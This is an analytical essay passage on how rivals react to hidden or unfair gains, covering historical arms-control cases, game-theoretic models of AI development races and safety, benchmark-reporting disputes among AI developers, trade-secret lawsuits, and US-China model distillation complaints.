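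Americans had good reason to be alarmed, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. They could not count the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles, and American intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of them by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the country, analysts estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers.

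The American response to Sputnik is strong evidence that a frightening gain of uncertain size can provoke a large response even when no one has cheated. It differed from the responses in Cuba and the INF dispute because the United States tried to catch up and did not demand that the Soviet Union give up its satellite. American officials even saw an advantage in the launch, since it set a precedent for flying satellites over other countries, which the United States wanted to do for spying. The difference between losing to cheating and losing in open competition, if there is one, may be whether the loser tries to punish the winner as well as match it.

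The Washington Naval Treaty shows that an agreed disadvantage can also cause lasting resentment. In 1922, it allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% because they believed an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. A 70% ratio would have left the American fleet 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, slightly too weak to attack with confidence, but the 60% ratio allowed it to be 1.67 times as strong. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

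The two sides also judged the ratio by different standards. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (Powers, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fairness as equity from fairness as equality, and finds that Americans differ in which they emphasize. The American negotiators had based their proposal on each country's existing fleet, which can be defended as proportionate. Many Japanese officers objected that their country deserved equal treatment. In 1930, Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted a further treaty that extended limits to cruisers and other ships. A nationalist shot him that year, and he died in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired two years later.

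Even this agreement involved a hidden advantage. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams during the conference, so American negotiators knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed. Herbert Yardley, who had led the codebreakers, revealed this in a 1931 book, causing an outcry in Japan. The book gave critics of the treaty a new grievance, but Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start. Other events, including a 1924 American law barring Japanese immigrants, also turned Japanese opinion against the United States.

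Open agreement therefore did not prevent resentment, but it may have delayed the response. Japan observed the battleship limits for more than a decade, then left by giving the notice the treaty required. Without an agreement, the countries would probably have built many more battleships, though nobody can know whether Japan would have been less resentful in an open race it was likely to lose.

### How much the cases can prove

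These six cases are enough to disprove a simple rule about how states respond. A government may respond on a large scale when nobody has cheated, as the United States did after Sputnik. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk shows that a proven violation need not end a treaty, and France's reaction to AUKUS shows that deception can cause a serious quarrel even when the deceived state has nothing to fear.

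These cases cannot show how much secrecy or rule-breaking adds to the average response. Even if rule-breaking, secrecy and the size of the gain each had only two values, they could combine in eight ways, and there are fewer than eight cases. The cases also differ in the leaders involved, the weapons and the state of relations beforehand. Takei could present two groups with the same buildup and change only the promise, but historians cannot observe how the United States would have responded in October 1962 if the deployment had been announced.

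Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because people remember the hidden gains that caused a crisis. Some secrets never come out, and governments sometimes handle a discovery quietly. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons program in violation of a 1972 treaty, and Western governments learned its full extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The program was far more dangerous than the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the British and American governments pressed Gorbachev about it in private while still negotiating with him on other weapons. To estimate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to include such cases as well as the crises, and compare both with open gains of similar size that rivals tolerated.

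## Race models in which progress is hidden

Unlike historians, theorists can isolate the effect of secrecy by modeling a race mathematically and changing only what the competitors know about each other. Economists and political scientists have used this method to study races to build a powerful but dangerous technology, and they disagree about how secrecy affects the outcome. In some of their models, rivals who can see each other's progress are more likely to cause a disaster. In others, rivals can slow down only if they see each other's progress soon enough.

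In these models, a disaster is an accident that harms every competitor, such as losing control of an AI system. This is a different danger from an attack by one competitor on another, such as a preventive war.

### One choice about safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made these assumptions:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
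- Each team chooses once how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

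Safety can change a score by at most 1, so skill matters more than cutting corners when μ is large.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and both teams know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.4. That would give it almost a 40% chance of a working AI, which is better than losing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, because the other team would then have to abandon all precautions to overtake it and would gain nothing by winning. The leader therefore wins with an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution.

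If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak. With μ = 3, there is a 44% chance that both are weak enough to take risks. When capabilities are public, the teams take risks if their capabilities are within 1 of each other, which has a 56% chance of happening.

Teams that don't even know their own capability are the most careful. If one of them reduces its safety slightly below 1, its chance of winning rises by a third of the reduction. But it expects to win half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, so it loses more than it gains.

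The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) and range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues called this pattern a curse of too much information. The last row is an exception, because public information is safer than private information when enmity is moderate and capability matters little, though complete ignorance is still the safest.

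In 2013 they thought complete ignorance was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that sell frontier models know much more than that about their own abilities, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns, where the result depends on the numbers.

### How much a small lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Research involves luck, however, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states again choose a safety level once, and subtracting it from their capability gives their performance, k. State 1 wins with this probability:

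Pr(1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. If two states are level and one reduces its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6, and to 88% when m is 20. States are therefore much more tempted to reduce safety in a decisive race.

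Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less, because the weaker one is unlikely to win and the stronger one has little to fear. States that turn out to be close cut safety drastically to win.

Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, close rivals pose the greater danger, so public information is riskier than private information. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly become more careful because cutting corners no longer gains them much. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states willing to gamble, and they change their behavior more slowly. Public information is therefore safer below some level of decisiveness. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities of up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found the switch at a decisiveness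 of m = 6.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that they could build a bomb soon. The United States increased its spending enormously, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be very unlikely. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. Greater enmity would have had the same effect as greater decisiveness, so we can't tell from this history how much each contributed.

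Their examples from the Cold War have a similar weakness. They treat the American missile buildup of the late 1950s as a race with private information, in which the United States wrongly believed it was far behind, and the space race as one with public information, in which Sputnik revealed that the two countries were close. Yet both races involved the same two governments in the same years, and American officials took Sputnik as evidence about missiles. The mistaken American belief also fits the model poorly, because in the model a state may be ignorant of its rival's capability but is never misled about it.

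The model also leaves out what rivals infer from each other's silence, because neither state chooses what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest adding disclosure and spying in later work.

An extension of the model covers races in which the loser's tests are dangerous as well as the winner's. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer precautions. This raises the risk regardless of what the states know about each other.

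*Safety Not Guaranteed* also models races between states, focusing on when a state will use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up. If neither side is yet using the riskiest technologies, efforts to make them safer may achieve little, because states respond by taking more risks with them.

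### Restraint between rivals that can respond

A team that chooses only once cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. AI developers make decisions about speed again and again over years. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them. They assumed the following:

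- At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing as fast as possible). Its capability is the total of its past speeds.
- A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Firms that race therefore outrun it.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters arrive, and it may rise with the distance above the threshold. A hazard of 0.3 means about a 26% chance of disaster in one unit of time.
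- A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), where α is larger than β and both are positive. Firms discount future profits at the rate r, which is greater than α − β.

Pacing means both firms advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. If each firm can see the other's capability immediately, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the real, possibly changing, hazard.

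If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm does better by racing forever. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing in all circumstances are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not.

In the middle range, both firms may race even though both prefer pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The firm that slows down is safer for a short time but loses its lead.

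### What a delay in seeing progress changes

Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's latest work from its rival. Each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. The rival first sees the model at deployment, which is also when profits and danger begin. Both firms start out pacing.

A firm can now race for L units of time before its rival notices. By then it is ahead by L(1 − g). If the rival responds by racing, both move at top speed and the lead never closes. The value of this deviation, relative to current profit, is:

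B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) · ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

Λ(s) is the total hazard the firm has built up after racing for a time s. The first integral covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The factor in front of the second integral is the extra profit from the permanent lead. Pacing forever is worth:

P(0) = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

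Their Proposition 4 compares the two:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing is not an equilibrium for any lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α at any distance above the threshold, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than L*. This is the lag at which B(L*) = P(0).
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium for every lag.

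Take α = 1, β = 0.5, r = 1 and g = 0.5, with a hazard that is constant above the threshold. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from the AI industry. The two cutoffs are then 0.25 and 0.5, and P(0) is 1 / (1 − 0.25), or 1.333. With a hazard of 0.3, the formula for racing in secret becomes:

B(L) = 1.818 − 0.568 · e^(−0.55L)

This equals 1.333 when L is about 0.29. At that lag, a firm could build a lead of 0.14 before its rival noticed, which would raise its later profits by about 7%. If the lag is any longer, each firm does better by racing in secret, and pacing breaks down. The table gives the results for other hazards.

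| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing if the rival sees it at once, B(0) | Value of racing with a lag of 1, B(1) | Longest lag at which pacing survives, L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.72 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.18 | Pacing survives any lag |

The length of a lag in years depends on the annual discount rate that r = 1 represents. If that rate is 10%, one unit of time is ten years and a lag of 0.29 is almost three years. If it is 50%, the same lag is about seven months.

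Firms can sustain restraint at longer lags when the technology is more dangerous, because a disaster would also end the profits of the firm that raced in secret. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier to sustain. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.3 would sustain pacing at any lag. The firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and restraint would be easier if they took it into account.

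The threat to race in response to secret racing sustains pacing below the upper cutoff. It is believable because a firm that discovers secret racing does best by racing too. With a hazard of 0.3, giving up one unit of capability reduces the logarithm of the firm's profit by 1 but reduces its accumulated hazard by at most 0.6, whatever the firm believes about its rival's unseen work.

Proposition 4 shows when restraint is possible, but doesn't guarantee it, because racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. If the rival races, it pushes the frontier above the threshold anyway, so a firm that slows down loses profit without reducing the danger.

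Some assumptions make restraint look easier than it would be in practice. Firms see their rival's past capability perfectly, so they never mistake honest progress for cheating. If they could make that mistake, one false alarm would start a permanent race. Unreleased models are also assumed to be harmless in this version, but Toner told the Senate that companies already use theirs to automate their own work. If such models can cause a disaster, or speed up research before outsiders see them, secrecy may be more dangerous than the lag alone suggests. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance by embedding an outside evaluator.

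### When firms cannot tell who has stopped

Pacing lets firms speed up and slow down at will. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. They keep earning profits from what they have built.

At some point, the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit even for a firm that expects its rival to advance no further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too, so neither goes beyond that point.

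Suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The firm that stops first freezes its technology, while its rival keeps advancing, taking its customers and risking a disaster. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. In one example, with r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a constant hazard of 1, this equilibrium exists when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each still prefers to stop second, so they may go somewhat beyond the limit they would have kept to under perfect monitoring.

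Faster news does not always help if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that suspect their rival is irrational and will never stop. In the same example, firms can cooperate even if each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, because racing forever is worth so little when the hazard is 1.

If firms take an average of three units of time to learn that a rival has stopped, rational firms can both stop on an expected date. If the delay falls to one unit, they can't, because each would rather keep racing briefly until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. With a delay of half a unit, the rival learns soon enough that stopping first becomes worthwhile. An improvement in monitoring can therefore end cooperation that a further improvement restores.

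### Why the models disagree about information

The models allow different kinds of response. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once. It can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, because it has no later chance to reward or punish what the rival does. The same is true of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which adds market structure to a similar one-off choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm keeps watching its rival and can change course, so information lets it respond to the rival's restraint by holding back too.

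The two papers also differ in what rivals learn about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, they learn capability levels, which show how close the race is. The most dangerous case is when two rivals learn that they are exactly level, because they then abandon all precautions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they learn about compliance, which shows whether a rival is still holding back. Two level firms on the safety threshold can both hold back indefinitely, as long as each can soon see that the other is doing so.

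The models also differ in their prizes. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms keep earning money, so they have something to lose for as long as they survive.

AI developers in 2026 release new models every few months and watch each other's releases, so their competition looks more like a series of responses than a single choice. The argument for showing compliance is therefore more relevant to them than the argument for hiding capability. But developers may come to believe that the first to reach some level of capability will win everything, with little time for anyone to respond. Their situation would then be closer to a highly decisive one-off race, and learning that a rival was close could make them more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may play a different role where rivals can make agreements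 and respond to each other over time.

### Races without resentment

None of these models includes resentment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that discovers secret racing starts to race because racing is now more profitable. The models can show that fear and self-interest are enough to make hidden progress destabilizing, but they cannot show whether rivals respond more strongly to a gain won by cheating than to an equal gain won lawfully.

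In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., enmity measures how much one side minds the other's success, however the other achieved it. Both papers fix enmity before the race begins, so it doesn't represent resentment that develops during the race. If rivals did become more hostile after discovering that they had been deceived, enmity would rise. In the two-team example with μ = 3 and public capabilities, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 16% to 30%.

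In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, resentment might matter less to the initial punishment than to what happens afterward, because the punishment is already a permanent race. Two purely self-interested firms might find a way to return to pacing if both would profit. A firm that resented the deception might refuse, like the responders in the ultimatum game who gave up money rather than accept an unfair offer.

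## How AI developers respond to rivals' opaque results and suspected theft

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms see a rival's progress perfectly, though sometimes late. Real developers judge one another largely by scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and rarely know everything that went into a rival's score. They also don't know what their engineers take with them when they leave for a rival. Both kinds of uncertainty have led to public disputes since early 2025, and several of the accusers competed with the company they accused.

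### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor chooses the better answer. LMArena converts the votes into a score for each model. Developers advertise their models' ranks. LMArena let them enter models under code names before release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study by academics and by researchers at the AI developer Cohere, found that a few companies made heavy use of private testing on LMArena. According to Cohere, the study covered 2 million LMArena contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Developers could publish their best score and withdraw the others, but LMArena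 did not state this in any official policy.

Taking the best of several attempts raises a score even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that enters one copy gets no such advantage. In practice the versions differ, so the highest scorer may also be the one that voters really prefer.

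Competitors could not see how many attempts a developer had made to get a score, but the researchers found indirect signs of multiple attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on March 4, 2025. The researchers argued that a developer was unlikely to take first place twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

The leaderboard operator LMArena, since renamed Arena, thanked its critics and promised improvements in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but it disputed some of their figures. It said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the study's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama that anyone can download. It also disputed that private testing could add 100 points or more to a score. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

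The dispute came weeks after another over Llama 4. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the version that had done well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. By September 2025, LMArena had a policy of listing only generally available models and had begun to publicly log every change to its methods. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, since it competes on the leaderboard and, according to the study, had not previously submitted private versions. But it published evidence that LMArena could check, and LMArena challenged parts of that evidence without denying that private testing took place.

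### Access to a secret exam

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch kept most of them unpublished so that developers could not train on the answers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Its contract kept Epoch from revealing the funding until about the time of the o3 announcement. An Epoch contractor then complained on the LessWrong forum that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.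 An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the material to guide o3's development.

Outsiders could not check either statement. Epoch was still preparing a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%. That does not prove that OpenAI misreported its score, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have used more computing power.

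OpenAI broke no known rule by paying for the FrontierMath benchmark, and a contract required Epoch AI to keep quiet about it. The contributors objected because they had helped build the test without knowing that one of the companies it would measure was paying for it. Epoch AI promised in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It did not exclude OpenAI, which had already commissioned harder problems.

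### An early announcement at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its 35 points out of 42 were just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the model's answers, so mathematicians could check them, but revealed little about the model. Three former medalists had graded the answers for the company. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the Olympiad's officials had certified.

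Joseph Myers, who helped grade the contest, said the organizers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, to avoid drawing attention from the students. He called OpenAI's timing rude. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had never received that request, and that it had waited until the ceremony was over, as one organizer had asked. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had held back out of respect for the organizers' wishes and announced its result once they gave permission. A DeepMind researcher added that nobody could claim a medal without the official grading guidelines, since losing a single point would have meant silver.

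Most of what outsiders know about the request comes from social media posts by people with a stake in the argument, so the evidence is anecdotal. If Brown's account is right, OpenAI had not agreed to the rule that others accused it of breaking. DeepMind had matched OpenAI's score and lost only the chance to announce first. The organizers had no contract with OpenAI and could punish it only by criticizing it publicly.

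### Two scores for one model

A benchmark's operator can also face a complaint even if it publishes everything about its method. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games whose rules the player has to work out. The nonprofit ARC Prize tests a model by connecting it to the games through a harness, the software that determines what the model sees and can remember between moves.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on July 29, OpenAI blamed the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize older material, as its commercial products do,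 the model's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface. The "Provider Adapter" uses memory features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

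| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers and will now report results from both harnesses. Its written testing policy includes both and allows it to remove manipulated results and ban those responsible. The timing suggests that OpenAI's complaint influenced the change, but does not prove it. ARC Prize still cannot read the reasoning that the adapter carries forward. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the published results cost more than $17,000.

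Even after both scores were published, many reports confused them, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two models had used different harnesses. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Critics also disagreed about whether the adapter was unfair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and out of rivals' reach, while The Next Web says it relies on documented features any developer can use. A rival cannot run its own model through OpenAI's service, but it can build similar software. According to The Next Web, Nvidia did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which then cleared every level. The Strands Agents team, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims a self-reported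 score of 99.95% for the same model, compared with 30.16% on the official test. The team may have used the public games, which anyone can practice on.

OpenAI was less open about changes to its own announcement. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. The mathematics score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Astra's reported rate of false statements fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Some of the changes favored Anthropic. OpenAI said such results normally vary by a few points and that it had corrected them to give its best estimates.

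A draft for journalists also gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the final page gave 99.99%. These figures are close to ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. That would be a small version of the selective reporting that Cohere's researchers criticized on Chatbot Arena.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused the industry of rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were routine, but suggested companies should have to explain any revision to a published score.

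### What a trade-secret plaintiff must prove

A company that suspects theft needs to know what happened inside its rival, whereas someone who doubts a test score can often rerun the test. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI within a few months. It claimed that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. A month earlier, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, xAI had sued one former employee.

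Suing the new employer is harder than suing the employee. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the plaintiff has to show that the information was secret, that the new employer itself wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it, and that the new employer knew or had reason to know it was someone else's secret.

Some American states let a court infer that an engineer who moves to a similar job will inevitably use what he knows. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that California rejects this idea because it would in effect stop people from changing jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let the company revise it. She found that allegations about OpenAI's own conduct were "notably absent," according to *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026). The legal reporter Daniel Schrager wrote that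 she also refused to hold OpenAI responsible for the employees' conduct, because they did not yet work there when they allegedly took the material.

xAI's revised case came down to one recruiting presentation, in which the engineer Xuechen Li allegedly revealed training techniques for its Grok 4 model. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* sets out what the court would have had to infer about OpenAI's knowledge:

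- Li showed or read out a slide marked "confidential".
- OpenAI's engineers understood that the material was confidential to xAI, and that the word did not refer to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private.
- They also realized that it was a trade secret and not merely sensitive.

Even if each inference were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34%. The judge did not calculate probabilities. Each step had an innocent explanation, and when such an explanation is equally plausible, a plaintiff has to offer facts that tend to rule it out. xAI had none. She also held that passively hearing a secret is not the same as acquiring it. On June 15 she dismissed the case without letting xAI revise it again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that, in her view, asking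 a recruit about past work is not encouraging theft.

The best evidence would probably have been in OpenAI's internal messages and code. A plaintiff can usually demand such records only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, but it may need those records to write a complaint that survives. After the first dismissal, xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. The court refused, saying that plaintiffs must investigate before they sue. European trade officials can assume unfavorable facts about an exporter that withholds its accounts, but xAI could not ask the judge to do the same with OpenAI.

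OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. xAI has appealed the dismissal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, looks stronger. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept an Apple laptop and used a security flaw to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also claims that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews, and that he and his colleagues gave recruits an internal document on how Apple checks departing employees. These claims are unproven, and OpenAI can cite a 2020 case in which Apple successfully argued that a company may hire people who know a competitor's business.

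According to the complaint, Liu used Apple's own network and sent messages to a colleague who still worked there. Both leave records that Apple can examine without OpenAI's help. Physical parts are also easier to trace than a training technique that an engineer remembers, so the law may protect AI developers least where their most valuable secrets are techniques of this kind.

### Whether developers punish secrecy or losing

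Some of the people who objected, including FrontierMath's contributors and the Olympiad's officials, had nothing to lose commercially. They resented how OpenAI or Epoch had behaved, but did little more than complain in public. Their complaints suggest that concealment, or ignoring a request, can cause a grievance without any competitive loss.

Competitors' motives are harder to separate because the company that complains has often fallen behind. After a score of 7.8%, OpenAI objected to a harness whose workings were public. Its technical argument was reasonable, but developers, like the losers in the Swedish experiments, are probably quicker to fault a procedure that went against them. xAI had openly lost eight employees, which would have hurt it even if none had taken anything. Elon Musk has said that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, so a general objection to taking from rivals does not explain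 the lawsuit well.

Accusers can gain even if they are wrong, because a public charge may discourage a rival's customers and a lawsuit may deter engineers from leaving. While asking for money, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk had posted about xAI's suit before OpenAI received a copy, and argued that he cared more about publicity than about the case. If courts make failed plaintiffs pay, companies may bring fewer weak claims, but they may also drop sound ones when the rival holds the evidence. American companies and individuals filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, although most had nothing to do with AI.

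These disputes are few and all became public, and nobody has counted how often developers notice a rival's concealment and do not respond. In the known cases, a developer's response depended heavily on the options it had. When a harness was documented, other companies built their own. Benchmark operators could change their rules within months, while a company that had lost engineers could only sue or try to hire replacements.

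New testing rules can also reduce transparency. Soon after Astra's launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis added more private questions to its index so that developers could not prepare for them. A developer that scores badly on those questions cannot check whether they were fair.

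## The dispute between the United States and China over model distillation

xAI and Apple could at least sue OpenAI in a court whose orders it must obey. An American developer that suspects a Chinese company of copying its model has less to gain from a lawsuit, because the staff and records it would need are in China. During 2026, American developers took their complaints about distillation to their own government instead, and an argument about customer accounts became a dispute between the United States and China.

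### From customer accounts to a White House memorandum

When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February, it attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the total.

DeepSeek may still have gained a lot. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a much smaller project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to build 10,750 examples for further training an Alibaba model.

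Anthropic said DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A model trained on such explanations can learn how to work through a problem as well as the answer. It also said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Those grades supply the scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

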